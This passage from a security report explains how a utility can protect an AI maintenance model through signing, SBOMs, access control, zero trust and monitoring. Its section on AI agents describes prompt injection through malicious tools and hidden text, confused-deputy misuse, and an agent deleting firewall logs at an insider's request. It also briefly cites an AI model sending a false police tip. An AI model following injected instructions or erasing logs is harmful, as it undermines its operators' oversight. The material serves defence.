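The Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, claims in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing completely eliminates the risk of a model-sharing site altering a model. This is true only if users check the signature and know whose it should be. Otherwise, an attacker could delete the signature or sign the altered model with a different account. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* therefore gives customers the exact email address that must appear as the signer's.

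### From the vendor's build to the plant

A new version of the generator model could reach the plant as follows:

1. When training ends, the vendor's build pipeline hashes the weights, code and default settings and signs the list. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication.
2. After testing, the vendor's release manager adds a second signature with a key on a hardware token, which works only when someone touches it.
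3. The utility downloads the model to a machine outside the control network, checks both signatures against the keys in its contract, and then screens and tests the files.
4. An engineer at the utility sets the alarm threshold to 50%, hashes the complete set of files, including this setting, and signs the new list with the utility's own key. The vendor can't do this step because the settings differ between plants.
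5. The plant's server checks the utility's signature and every hash each time it loads the model. It accepts no other key, so even a genuine vendor update can't run until the utility has approved it.

The server should read the model files into memory once, then hash and load that same copy. If it hashed the files on disk and then read them again to load them, someone could swap them between the two reads. The server can also enforce rules unrelated to the signature, such as a ban on pickle files.

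If the check fails, the server should refuse to load the files and alert staff. The cause may well be harmless, such as an interrupted copy or an expired certificate, but the server can't tell these from an attack. If the previous version is still running, it can continue. Otherwise, maintenance returns to fixed intervals while someone compares the hashes file by file. A mismatch in the settings file alone may mean a colleague changed the threshold without recording it.

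If the check stops a model from loading, staff may be tempted to switch off the check to get the model running again. They have little reason to do this for the generator's model, since nobody needs its predictions within the hour. Blocking a model is riskier when it runs in a local controller that balances loads or holds a safe state. Such a model needs conventional control that can take over, and CISA advises operators to make sure their safety and incident procedures include ways to bypass or replace an AI system.

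### Why a model's name is not enough

Developers often fetch a model with one line of code that contains an account name and a model name, such as "examplevendor/bearing-model". The hosting site supplies whatever is currently stored under that name. The vendor, or someone with the vendor's password, can replace the weights at any time.

Someone else can also take over the name. If the vendor closes its account, or renames it after a merger, some sites may let a stranger register the old name and publish a different model under it. Every program that still uses the old name would then download the stranger's model, without any break-in. The fake torchtriton package exploited a similar confusion over names.

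Developers can prevent a program from downloading a different model than the one approved by pinning an exact version. Many sites that host models give each saved version a commit hash, an identifier calculated from its contents and history. A request that includes the hash either returns that version or fails. A label such as "v3.2" is weaker because the account's owner can move it to different files. Developers also need to pin any code or settings that the program fetches from elsewhere.

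The owner of a pinned version can delete it, so the utility should keep its own copy. Pinning also stops automatic updates, so somebody has to watch for fixes.

### What an SBOM for AI should list

In December 2025, CISA advised operators to demand a software bill of materials from operational technology vendors and to ask about the supply chain of any AI models in their products. It also recommended a written policy on how the vendor may use the operator's data, covering where the data is stored, how it is transmitted and encrypted, and whether the vendor may train models on it.

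That guidance referred readers to a draft list of SBOM contents and an early G7 paper. Newer documents have replaced the draft and expanded on the G7 paper. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with 17 partner agencies, lists 17 data fields. Nine describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date and signature. The other eight describe each component, including its producer, version, licence and hash. The SBOM should cover all dependencies, including the dependencies of dependencies. If a field is empty, the SBOM's author has to state whether the information is unknown or withheld.

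CISA adds no special fields for AI in this document, but the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) had done so in May. Its voluntary list has 50 elements in seven groups: the SBOM itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. An entry for the generator model, with invented details, might include the following:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model name and version | Bearing failure predictor 3.2.0 |
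| Producer and date | Example Vendor Ltd, 14 September 2026 |
| Identifier | Commit 7d41c09e… |
| Hash of the weights | SHA-256: 5be09a17… |
| Description | Predicts failures 30 days ahead; unreliable below 20% load |
| Model properties | Neural network with 12.5 million weights; safetensors format |
| Inputs and output | Bearing temperature and 12 other readings; probability of failure |
| Training data | Ten years of historian readings and repair records; SHA-256: c2f6813b…; commercially sensitive |
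| Dependencies | Historian reader 4.1 and 38 other packages, each with its own entry |
| Settings file | Alarm threshold of 50%; SHA-256: 08d7e4aa… |
| Licence | Commercial |
| Security controls | Signed model files; read-only access to plant data |
| Unknown | Firmware versions of two older sensors |
| Withheld | Training settings |
| SBOM author and signature | Example Vendor Ltd; signed |

The settings file deserves an entry because it holds the alarm threshold, even though CISA lets authors leave out files that contain no code.

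When researchers discover a flaw in the historian reader, the utility can search its SBOMs to find every affected product within minutes. It can also check whether the files on its server match the listed hashes. But the list is only as reliable as its author, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group warns that an SBOM adds little security unless organisations connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. The group considered adding an element for how autonomously a system acts but decided against it. A utility should still ask about autonomy, because it affects how much damage a compromised model could do.

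Some developers already publish similar records. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes one for the Granite models. Software can read this record automatically, unlike the text descriptions that accompany most models on Hugging Face.

### Hardware attestation

An intruder who fully controls the plant's server could switch off the signature check and still make the screen show "verified". Hardware attestation makes this harder by using a separate security chip to produce evidence of what the server loaded. A typical system works as follows:

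1. As the server starts, each program hashes the next one before running it and sends the hash to the chip. The program that loads the model does the same with the model files.
2. The chip combines each new hash with the value it already holds: new value = hash(old value, new hash). Software can't set this value directly, so malware can't erase the record of an earlier step.
3. A second computer sends the chip a random number. The chip signs this number together with its current value, using a key that never leaves the chip. An intruder can't reuse an old answer because the random number is different each time.
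4. The second computer compares the value with the one expected for the approved software and model. If they differ, it alerts staff and stops passing on the server's predictions.

This evidence covers only what the server loaded. An attacker who exploits a flaw in a running program might later change the weights in memory without affecting the recorded value. A legitimate update changes the recorded value, so it will cause a false alarm if staff forget to update the expected value.

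Older OT equipment often lacks a suitable chip, but the generator model could run on a newer server beside the old controllers, since it only needs to read their data. On rented machines, confidential computing can provide similar evidence about the protected area of the processor, but the weaknesses of current AI chips described earlier also apply.

### Known-good backups and rollback

CISA advises operators to define a known good state so they can recognise when to restore a system from backup. For the generator model, the backup has to include the weights, settings, code and exact package versions, because old weights may not work with new software. At least one copy should be offline, where an intruder on the network can't reach it. The utility should also practise restoring the model on the test rig.

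An attacker could use rollback to restore an old version with a known weakness, which would pass the signature check because its signature is still valid. The server therefore needs a signed list of permitted versions. If version 3.2 causes trouble, the utility can return to 3.1 but not to 2.8, which was taken off the list because it missed failures in cold weather. Adding an old version back should require approval from two people.

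The newest backup may have been trained on altered data. Suppose the utility retrains its model every January, April, July and October, and discovers in November that someone altered the repair records in February. The April, July and October versions all learned from those records, so January's is the most recent one it can trust. Keeping two years of 50-megabyte models takes only 400 megabytes. However, January's model may have become less accurate by November, and inspections at fixed intervals could be safer until the utility has trained a new one.

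### Cloud models that change without notice

A customer who reaches a model over the internet receives only its answers, so they can't hash its files. The vendor may replace the model, change its instructions or adjust its settings while the product name stays the same. Even an improvement can cause problems if it changes how often the model raises an alarm.

SBOMs are also harder to use with cloud software. CISA notes that this software changes so often that a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the vendor and the customer. It suggests that customers could automatically retrieve snapshots of the software's current contents, but leaves the details for future work.

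A contract can require the vendor to offer fixed versions, give perhaps 60 days' notice before withdrawing one, and keep a signed record of which version produced each answer. The utility still has to trust the vendor to comply, but it can partly check by sending the model the same 200 past readings every night and comparing the answers with stored ones. An unchanged predictive model should give the same results apart from tiny rounding differences. If an update changed 1% of all predictions, a check using 200 randomly chosen readings would have about a 13% chance of missing it, and a check using 500 would have less than a 1% chance.

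Language models are harder to test this way because their answers vary even when nothing has changed. The utility would have to compare the model's accuracy over many runs, and it could still miss a small change. A model whose output affects equipment should therefore run on the utility's own server whenever possible.

### What a valid signature can't prove

A signature proves a model's origin and integrity but not that it is harmless, so a model with a backdoor can have a valid signature. CoSAI acknowledges that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance or robustness. A vendor can add signed claims, such as a test score, but the signature shows only who made them. If a claim turns out to be false, customers can stop trusting that vendor.

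Signatures also fail when an attacker steals the signing key or takes control of the system that uses it. CoSAI warns that traditional signing keys can leak, citing SolarWinds, and calls short-lived certificates an emerging standard. But such certificates would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, in which the intruder altered the software before the company signed it, or the second LiteLLM attack described earlier, in which the attacker controlled the pipeline that signed the release.

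A vendor can reduce this risk by training the model on two separately managed machines and comparing hashes of the resulting weights. If an attacker tampers with only one machine, the hashes won't match. But they can also differ without tampering, because both machines have to use the same random numbers and rounding differences can still change the weights slightly. The method is feasible for a small generator model but much harder for a large language model.

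Once a vendor discovers that someone has stolen its key, it has to tell customers which signatures to reject. A plant without an internet connection may not receive the warning for weeks. Until then, the utility's own signature limits the damage, because the plant's server won't load anything signed only with the vendor's key. This makes the utility's key a more attractive target, so it should be kept on a hardware token in a safe that takes two people to open.

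## Who should have access to a model, and how is that enforced?

A signature check keeps unapproved models off the plant's server only if nobody can switch off the check or misuse the signing key. Access control limits who can do either. It also has to cover the training data, code, weights, settings, query interface, and the path from the model's output to equipment, because "access to the model" can mean access to any of these.

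Anyone with write access to the data, code, weights or settings can tamper with them in the ways described earlier, while read access is enough to steal them. The query interface accepts readings and returns predictions. The path from output to equipment covers everything between a prediction and a physical action. For the generator, this includes a planner who issues work orders, but in another plant the output might go straight to a controller.

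Most staff need only the query interface, but unlimited queries help an attacker find readings that the model misjudges. Trying every value of 12 readings takes 12,000 tests, as in the trigger search described earlier. With a limit of 100 predictions a day per office account, that search would take four months from one account, but only 12 days from ten stolen accounts. The limit therefore mainly gives the utility time to notice the attack.

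### An access table for the generator model

The table gives each role the least access that its work requires. "With approval" means that a second person has to agree.

| Role | Training data | Code | Weights | Settings | Queries | Path to equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data scientist | Reads a copy | Proposes changes | Trains new versions but can't install them | Proposes changes | Test version only | None |
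| Control engineer | Reads; corrects errors with approval | Reviews changes | Installs tested versions with approval | Changes them with approval | Yes | Adds connections with approval |
| Control-room operator | None | None | None | Reads them | Yes | Requests inspections; can switch the model off |
| Vendor | Only what the contract allows | Maintains its own product | Supplies signed versions but can't install them | Suggests values | During approved sessions | None |
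| Maintenance contractor | Adds repair records but can't edit old ones | None | None | None | Predictions for assigned jobs | Repairs equipment under a work order |
| AI agent in development | Reads synthetic data | Proposes changes | None | None | Test version only | None |
| AI agent in operation | Reads repair records | None | None | None | Yes | Drafts work orders for a person to approve |

No one listed in the table can both create a new version of the model and install it. A data scientist who hid a backdoor in the model would still need a control engineer and a second person to install it in the plant, though they might do so without knowing about the backdoor.

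Maintenance contractors' access is easy to overlook. Contractors have to record their repairs, and those records become training data for the model's next version, so a contractor can add false data by entering false records. Contractors can't change old records, but someone still has to check the new ones against invoices before training.

The data policy in the vendor's contract should also cover access from abroad or through a cloud service, which CISA advises operators to look into.

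At a small utility, one person may be both data scientist and control engineer, so the second approver has to be someone else, such as the maintenance engineer who already reviews code changes. Someone who changes jobs, such as a data scientist who becomes a control engineer, should lose the old permissions. Reviewing six permissions for each of 40 people takes four hours at one minute per permission, which a utility can manage once a year.

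### How logins and permissions stop an attacker

Authentication establishes which person or program is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that request is allowed. Authentication failed in Muleshoe, where the attackers guessed a password. In the Australian scenario, the update agent had a valid account, but it was able to delete firewall logs because nobody had limited what the account could do.

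Under role-based rules, the utility assigns permissions to roles like those in the table, then assigns people to those roles. A thief with a contractor's password gets only a contractor's permissions. But these permissions don't depend on time, device or location, so the thief can use them at 3 a.m. from an unknown laptop outside the plant.

Attribute-based rules also take the circumstances into account. For example, a control engineer might be able to change the alarm threshold only from a workstation inside the plant and only while a change request is open. Someone who steals the engineer's password can't use it to change the threshold from their own computer. The drawback is that the rules depend on other systems. If the database of change requests fails, the engineer can't change the threshold.

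Many systems use multifactor authentication, which requires two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a six-digit code from a phone. This stops an attacker who has only guessed or bought the password. A fake login page can get around it by asking for both the password and the code and passing them to the real site within seconds.

Phishing-resistant login prevents a fake site from capturing anything it can use to log in. A hardware security key, for example, signs a message that is valid only for the real site's address. Such a key would probably have stopped the attacker who posed as npm's support staff in September 2025.

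A security key protects the login but not the session that follows. After login, the site gives the user's computer a token that keeps the user logged in, and malware can copy that token. The October attack on LiteLLM apparently relied on stolen tokens. Sensitive actions, such as installing a model, should therefore require another touch of the key.

Temporary privileges, also known as just-in-time access, shorten the time in which stolen credentials work. If a vendor needs two hours of access every quarter, a temporary account is open for eight hours a year, compared with 8,760 for a permanent one. Someone who stole the vendor's password on a random day would wait about six weeks on average for the next session, during which the utility could change the password.

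Requiring two people to approve each change stops a lone insider, or a thief who controls one account. Each approver should use their own hardware key on their own computer. Both should see the actual change, such as "alarm threshold raised from 50% to 95%", because they can't judge a change from a reference number. The rule still fails if the two conspire, or if one approves without checking because they trust the other.

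CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends a wider review when a change affects OT. Engineers check that the change will work, and other reviewers consider safety, the equipment's physical limits, disruption to operations and long-term maintenance. Staff back up the whole system immediately before and after the change. This is a lot of work for a new alarm threshold, but it makes sense for a new access rule, which could lock out the plant's operators.

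### Zones, jump hosts and one-way transfer

Login rules can't protect a device that doesn't require a login, so OT networks also restrict which machines can communicate. Engineers divide the network into zones of machines that do related work, and firewalls allow only the necessary connections between zones. An intruder who tries to move from one machine to another (lateral movement) must get past a firewall at each zone boundary. CISA recommends separating safety systems from ordinary controls and designing each zone to keep working if it loses contact with the rest.

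People who connect from outside should be able to get in only through a jump host, a well-protected computer in a buffer network (often called a demilitarised zone) between the office and the plant. The user logs in there with two factors, and the jump host opens the connection to the plant. The user's laptop never communicates directly with a controller, so malware on the laptop can't search the plant's network by itself, though it may still be able to misuse the session while the user is connected.

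The office and the plant need separate login systems too. Many companies keep their user accounts in Microsoft's Active Directory. CISA warns that intruders such as Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, copy credentials from this directory after breaking into an office network. If the plant accepts the same accounts, the stolen credentials work there as well.

One-way transfer is the strictest form of separation. A data diode enforces it in hardware, typically with a light source on the plant's side and only a light sensor on the other, so no software error can make it carry a signal back. Because no request for a lost message can reach the sender, the sender has to number its messages and repeat them.

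For the generator model, a program in the plant could push 13 readings through the diode every minute to a server on the office network. That server wouldn't need a plant password or an open connection into the plant. An attacker who took over the server could falsify the predictions but couldn't reach the historian or a controller.

The predictions can't return through the diode, but they don't need to, because the maintenance planner works in the office. If operators in the control room also want to see them, the simplest solution is to put a separate office screen there.

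A model that has to respond within seconds belongs inside the plant, in its own zone. Some controllers can set permissions for individual data points, so the model could read a vibration value without being able to write any value. Staff have to bring each new version of the model into the plant, often on a USB drive, which can also carry malware. CISA recommends encrypting the data on such drives, checking signatures before allowing access, and opening the files in isolation where possible.

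Some connections between zones have to stay open, and attackers can use them. An engineering workstation must be able to program a controller, so an attacker who takes over the workstation can use the same connection, as Eurasia Review's *The Cyberattack That Matters Most May Never Steal A File* points out. Requiring a second factor, often a physical one, for changes to a controller's program reduces the danger. On many controllers, someone has to turn a key on the device before it accepts a new program, though this doesn't help if staff leave the key in the programming position.

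### What the zero-trust guidance adds

Zones alone let machines in the same zone trust one another. Zero trust is based on the assumption that an intruder is already inside, so it requires checks between those machines too. In offices, software on each computer does many of these checks. Old controllers can't run that software, and CISA considers it "neither reasonable nor feasible" to apply the office methods to operational technology (OT) without changes.

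CISA's April 2026 guide, written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, advises operators to start by listing every device. They usually do this by listening to network traffic, because an active scan can knock an old device offline. If a device can't check its users, the operator should check them before they reach it, for instance at the jump host. When equipment reaches the end of its life, the operator should replace it with devices that support logins and secure communication.

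The guide also prioritizes digital signatures over encryption for most messages inside the plant. If a signature's certificate expires, the message is still readable and the process can continue, whereas an expired certificate on an encrypted connection might stop the process. Encryption matters more for data that leaves the plant or crosses a telephone company's network.

This advice covers OT in general, so operators have to work out how it applies to AI. For the generator model, it mainly means that the plant shouldn't trust the AI server just because the utility owns it. CISA bases its advice on known attacks and the agencies' experience, and gives no figures for how many break-ins each measure would prevent.

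On 8 October 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published its own zero-trust guidance for OT. MeriTalk's *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology* lists the guidance's main audience as the owners and operators of national security systems, military networks and defence-industry networks. The NSA says the guidance also applies to people who protect critical infrastructure elsewhere. The guidance has much the same aims as CISA's but focuses more on AI. According to ExecutiveGov, the NSA warns that adding AI to OT gives attackers new openings, and that attackers use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. The NSA's announcement set no deadline for adopting the measures.

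Other US bodies are also moving toward zero trust. The Pentagon's November 2025 guidance lists 84 minimum and 21 advanced zero-trust activities for OT, according to Federal News Network's *Five stages to secure military operational technology using zero trust* (2026). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), a draft revision open for comment until 30 November, adds advice on zero trust and on protecting the functions administrators use to manage systems.

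Many organisations have more basic problems. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes recent attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Coalition Urges CISA to Mandate Federal OT Security* reports that two years after the deadline, only seven of 22 federal civilian agencies had fully met the requirements for an inventory of connected devices.

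An operator can't control access to a device it doesn't know about. A small water utility would gain far more from finding its controllers, taking them off the internet and changing their passwords than from writing attribute-based access rules.

### AI agents as users

The easiest way to set up an AI agent is to let it use the account of whoever started it. It then has all of that person's permissions, and no one can tell from the logs whether the person or the agent acted. May 2026 joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. A registry lists every approved agent and its role, and other systems refuse any agent or key that isn't on the list. Staff need to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are actually running, partly because some agents can create others.

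An agent's credentials should expire when its job ends, and it should need new ones for any action with serious consequences. The Directorate gives the example of a customer-support agent that checks its permissions only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component that the agent uses. The agent still relies on its old permissions, so the attacker can use the agent to manage customers' accounts and then move on to the agents that handle bills and refunds. Checking permissions at every request would limit the damage.

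The guidance also restricts agents to approved versions of approved tools. A malicious tool can reply with instructions that take control of the agent. Attackers can publish tools under familiar names, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. The Directorate therefore wants descriptions to follow a standard, neutral format.

A trusted agent can also act for someone who lacks the necessary permission, a problem known as the confused deputy. In another of the Directorate's scenarios, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, then uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record the actions of a trusted agent.

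One defence is to allow an action only when both the agent and the person who requested it have permission. This rule would have stopped the insider who asked the update agent to clean up the firewall logs, because the insider didn't have permission to delete them. It doesn't stop an agent from following instructions hidden in a document, since the person who gave the agent the document may have permission for every action involved. Serious actions therefore also need a person's approval.

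The Directorate suggests dividing work among agents with separate roles, such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". In the generator's maintenance department, one agent could read predictions and repair records, a second could draft a schedule, and a third could enter work orders that a planner had approved. Text hidden in a repair record might mislead the first agent, but that agent has no tool for entering work orders. It could still pass the hidden instructions to the second agent, so the planner has to read the draft carefully.

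Under the guidance, several agents can approve actions with moderate consequences, but a person should also approve those with serious consequences. Several agents are a weak check if they all use the same language model, because text that misleads one may mislead the others. The people who design or run the system decide which actions need a person's approval, and the agent must not be able to change that decision or extend its own permissions. A person must approve any request to delete logs.

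During development, a coding agent can work on a temporary copy of the code, using synthetic readings and packages from the internal store. It proposes changes under its own name. It can't approve changes, start a release or read production passwords.

In operation, an agent should start with read-only access. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends extending an agent's permissions in stages as staff learn how it behaves, and reducing them automatically if it does something unexpected. In July, the Directorate also mentioned mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents if necessary.

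The joint guidance's limit to low-risk tasks allows drafting a work order, because a planner sees the draft first. It rules out cancelling an inspection, because an attacker would want the inspection to be missed.

### Old controllers and shared accounts

Most OT networks operate without authentication or encryption, according to CISA. Many old controllers obey any correctly formatted command, whoever sends it. Newer versions of some industrial protocols can check the sender, but plants often leave this feature off so that old and new devices can work together.

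A gateway can check the sender on the controller's behalf and pass on only permitted commands. It can't protect the controller from a machine on the same side of the gateway, so the AI server should be on the other side.

Control rooms often use one account for everyone on a shift, so that operators don't lose sight of the process while a colleague logs in. With a shared account, the utility may be unable to prove who changed a setting. Former employees may also remember the password, so the utility has to change it every time someone leaves.

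CISA accepts that some existing systems need shared accounts. For these, it recommends physical controls and procedures for departing staff, along with a password vault, which makes the shared password easier to change. The generator model runs on a newer server, so it can avoid most of the problem with shared accounts. Staff can view its predictions through the shared account, but anyone who wants to change the alarm threshold has to log in with their own account.

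### Vendors who connect from outside

Vendor access is risky because one support centre may serve many plants. If a vendor keeps a permanent connection to each of its 300 customers, an attacker who breaks into its support system could reach them all.

MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* reports advice from specialists at a December 2026 event. Walid Dimachkie of Appgate recommended assuming that a contractor's device is already compromised and never letting it connect directly to a critical system. Appgate sells access-control products, so it has an interest in this advice, but CISA's guide recommends similar measures. A support session for the generator model could work like this:

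1. The vendor asks to investigate a series of false alarms. A control engineer approves access to the AI server, and nothing else, from 10:00 to 12:00 on Tuesday.
2. The vendor's technician logs in to the jump host with a hardware key.
3. The jump host enters the AI server's password automatically, so the technician never sees it.
4. The engineer watches the session and can end it at any moment. The system records it and stores the recording outside the plant's network.
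5. Access ends at noon and the vault changes the password. If the technician recommends a new setting, the utility reviews it like any other change.

The process has to be quick. If the vendor waits three days for a session while the generator is out of service, someone may plug in a mobile modem to save time. CISA warns that slow approvals encourage such workarounds. Before introducing the new process, the utility should look for existing remote connections, because a forgotten modem would bypass all five steps.

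### When a locked-out operator is the greater danger

If a generator bearing overheats at 3 a.m., the operator has to stop the generator within minutes. If the login server has also failed and the second approver is asleep at home, a strict access rule could delay the shutdown and cause more damage than most attackers would.

The emergency stop should never depend on a login. For other urgent work, CISA recommends emergency access with procedures written in advance. This can include a break-glass account, which bypasses the usual restrictions for a short time and leaves a detailed record. The password might be kept in a sealed envelope in the control room, and logging in with it would immediately alert the plant manager.

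An attacker could also find the envelope, or create a false emergency so that someone opens it. The account should therefore have only the permissions an emergency requires. It should let staff operate the generator and bypass the AI model, but not change the model's weights, edit training data or delete logs.

The same reasoning applies to two-person approval. One person should be able to make a change that leaves the plant safer, such as switching off the generator model and returning to fixed inspections. Two people should always have to approve raising the alarm threshold, because a delay would at worst mean a few more hours of unnecessary warnings.

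People and AI agents also need different rules for a lost connection. An operator who can't reach the login server needs to keep working. At the December event, Justin Chin of Ping Identity, another access-control company, recommended registering contractors locally in advance so that they can still log in when the site is cut off. The Australian Signals Directorate wants agents to stop and ask a person when they are uncertain. The generator's maintenance agent should therefore do nothing if it can't confirm its permissions, since a planner can write the work order by hand.

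New access rules can lock people out by mistake. Chin suggested running gateways in monitoring-only mode at first, so that they record what they would have blocked without blocking it. If the trial shows that a rule would have stopped the night shift from acknowledging alarms, the utility can correct the rule before anyone gets hurt. Staff should also practise using the break-glass account, because an expired password would lock them out in a real emergency.

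## What can monitoring a model's use reveal, and what should follow an alarm?

Someone with a valid account can pass all the checks described so far, so often the only way to notice them is to watch what the account does. Monitoring can also reveal attempts to copy the model or change it, but an alarm is useful only if somebody has the time and authority to act on it.

### What to record

CISA advises operators to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, then log the inputs and outputs. The AI's own actions should appear under an identity that nobody could mistake for a person or an ordinary machine. For the generator model, each record could contain the following:

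| Record | Example | What it can help to find |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the request | Maintenance agent 2, acting for planner 7 | A person or agent acting outside their role |
| Time and computer | 03:12, unknown laptop | A stolen account |
| Input | Bearing temperature and 12 other readings | Copying of the model; false sensor readings |
| Output | 4% probability of failure | A changed model; a prediction altered on its way to the screen |
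| Model version and settings | Hash of version 3.2.0; alarm threshold of 50% | A swapped model or a changed threshold |
| Action taken | Planner postponed an inspection | An insider; decisions to check after an attack |

At one prediction a minute and 500 bytes per record, a year of these logs is about 260 megabytes, so the utility can easily keep them for several years. It may need to, because incidents are often discovered late. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives two examples from 2026. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. If a utility deleted its logs after 60 days and learned of an incident that late, it would no longer have the records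 from when the incident happened.

The logs belong on a separate system where neither the model's server nor an AI agent can change them. The Mitiga article also recommends checking an agent's account of its own actions. For example, the maintenance agent may report that it drafted one work order, while the work-order database shows that it also deleted another.

### Stolen accounts and insiders

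A thief often uses an account at different times, from different places or in different amounts than its owner does. If planner 7 normally requests 20 predictions a day from an office computer, 100 requests at 3 a.m. from an unknown laptop should raise an alarm. A thief who controls the planner's own computer during office hours is harder to notice.

An insider also logs in at normal times from a normal computer, so comparing their actions with independent records is more useful. For example, a contractor might keep entering "no fault found" for jobs where the storeroom issued a new bearing. Each entry could be an honest mistake, but a dozen would distort the next version of the model and be worth raising with the contractor. Few employees turn against their employer, so most alarms about insiders will be false, for the same reason that most malware alarms are.

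The best recent evidence of how well such monitoring works comes from red-team exercises, in which security specialists attack an organisation with its permission. These exercises simulate outsiders, but an outsider using a hijacked employee account leaves much the same traces as an insider.

### Two security teams under the same attack

In August 2026, CISA published the results of simultaneous exercises at a government services organisation and a water utility. Both had asked to be tested, according to Bennet (2026) in *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices*. CISA's team used similar methods against each and eventually took control of both networks.

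*CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the team entered the government organisation through a web application that still had its default password. It sent phishing emails from a trusted internal address and gained access to four workstations. A badly configured certificate system then let the team pose as administrators. The team reached every business system it had targeted without anyone noticing. It also read the security staff's emails and recorded their keystrokes to check whether it had been detected.

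The organisation's tools had raised alarms about the attack, but staff were also receiving thousands of false ones, many rated more severe. They looked at some of the real alarms, which concerned software for managing the organisation's computers, but marked them as false because they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did. The organisation had several security teams that couldn't see one another's alarms, and no written procedure for passing on a doubtful case.

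A water utility isolated three phished computers within 2, 10 and 20 minutes during a test by CISA's red team, according to WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026). The team could continue only by assuming that an attacker had already got in. It then found a plain-text password, took over the network's accounts and gained access to every employee's email. It also found a route towards the control network through a gateway computer. The team's program couldn't run there because the gateway had no outgoing internet access, and the utility's staff quarantined the machine.

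WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, credits the better result to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act, rather than to a bigger budget. This is plausible, but a test of two volunteer organisations can't show how much each factor mattered. The utility's monitoring was also uneven, flagging an unusual number of requests to its cloud email only after the team had gained access.

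In an earlier exercise with similarly poor results, nobody at a US federal agency noticed CISA's red team for five months, according to ITPro's *CISA breached a federal agency as part of its red team program*. CISA (2024) found that the agency collected and analysed its logs badly, and that it missed unfamiliar attacks because it relied on recognising known ones.

### Copying a model through its answers

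A thief who can query a model can train a copy on its answers. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* lists request limits as one defence. These limits only slow the theft, and they slow it less if the thief has several accounts.

A user's inputs can also reveal an attempt to copy the model. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) measures how far each new query is from the same user's earlier ones. These distances roughly follow a bell curve in normal use, but deviate from it when an attacker sends artificial inputs to copy the model. On models that recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs, the method detected all the copying attacks known at the time without a false alarm. An attacker who knows about the method can mix in ordinary queries to avoid detection, but this slows the copying.

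Generator readings are easier to check than images because physics limits which readings can occur together. A bearing at full load, for instance, isn't cold. Suppose an odd combination appears in one in 1,000 normal queries but in one in five from a thief exploring the model. At 100 queries a day, a normal account would produce an odd query about every ten days, while the thief's would produce about 20 a day.

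If 50 accounts each send 100 queries a day, and the utility investigates any account with three or more odd queries in a day, it can expect a false alarm about every four months. A thief could avoid this rule by spreading 20 odd queries over 20 accounts, so the utility should also watch the total number of odd queries across all accounts, which would rise from about 5 a day to about 25. A thief who sends only realistic readings would escape both checks, but the copy would be less reliable for rare conditions, where an attacker would most like to find the model's mistakes.

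### Has the model changed?

Each night, a separate computer can run the approved model on a sample of the day's logged inputs and compare the results with the logged outputs. A difference larger than a rounding error means the plant's server ran another model, used different settings or passed on an altered prediction. The operator can also compare the log with what the planner's screen displayed, in case someone changed the prediction after it left the server.

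This comparison can't detect a backdoor in the approved model, since both computers would give the same wrong answer. It also can't detect false readings, because both computers would process them the same way. To detect these problems, the operator has to compare predictions with what happens in the plant.

### A control chart for prediction errors

CISA suggests statistical process control for monitoring a maintenance model. This family of methods, long used in factories, separates ordinary variation from a real change. Its usual tool is a control chart, which plots a measurement over time and raises an alarm when the measurement crosses a limit.

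A forecast of failure within 30 days is a poor measurement for this purpose because the operator has to wait a month to check it, and failures are rare. Suppose the generator model also predicts the next day's average bearing temperature. The error is the actual temperature minus the prediction. During testing, the errors averaged zero with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so about two-thirds were within 2 degrees of zero.

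The simplest chart has fixed limits three standard deviations from the average, here at plus and minus 6 degrees. Suppose somebody tampers with the model so that its predictions are 2 degrees too low on average, which makes the errors average plus 2. An error must then be 4 degrees above average to cross the upper limit. The chance of crossing either limit on any one day is about 2.3%, so the alarm takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.0228, or 44 days. There is a 50% chance that the chart will raise no alarm in the first 30 days.

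A cumulative-sum chart adds up small errors that point in the same direction. For errors above zero, the rule is:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + today's error − 1)

Subtracting 1 degree, half a standard deviation, keeps ordinary variation from building up. The alarm sounds when the sum exceeds 10 degrees, or five standard deviations. A second sum does the same for errors below zero. Ten days after the tampering might look like this:

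| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (degrees) | 3 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Cumulative sum | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 |

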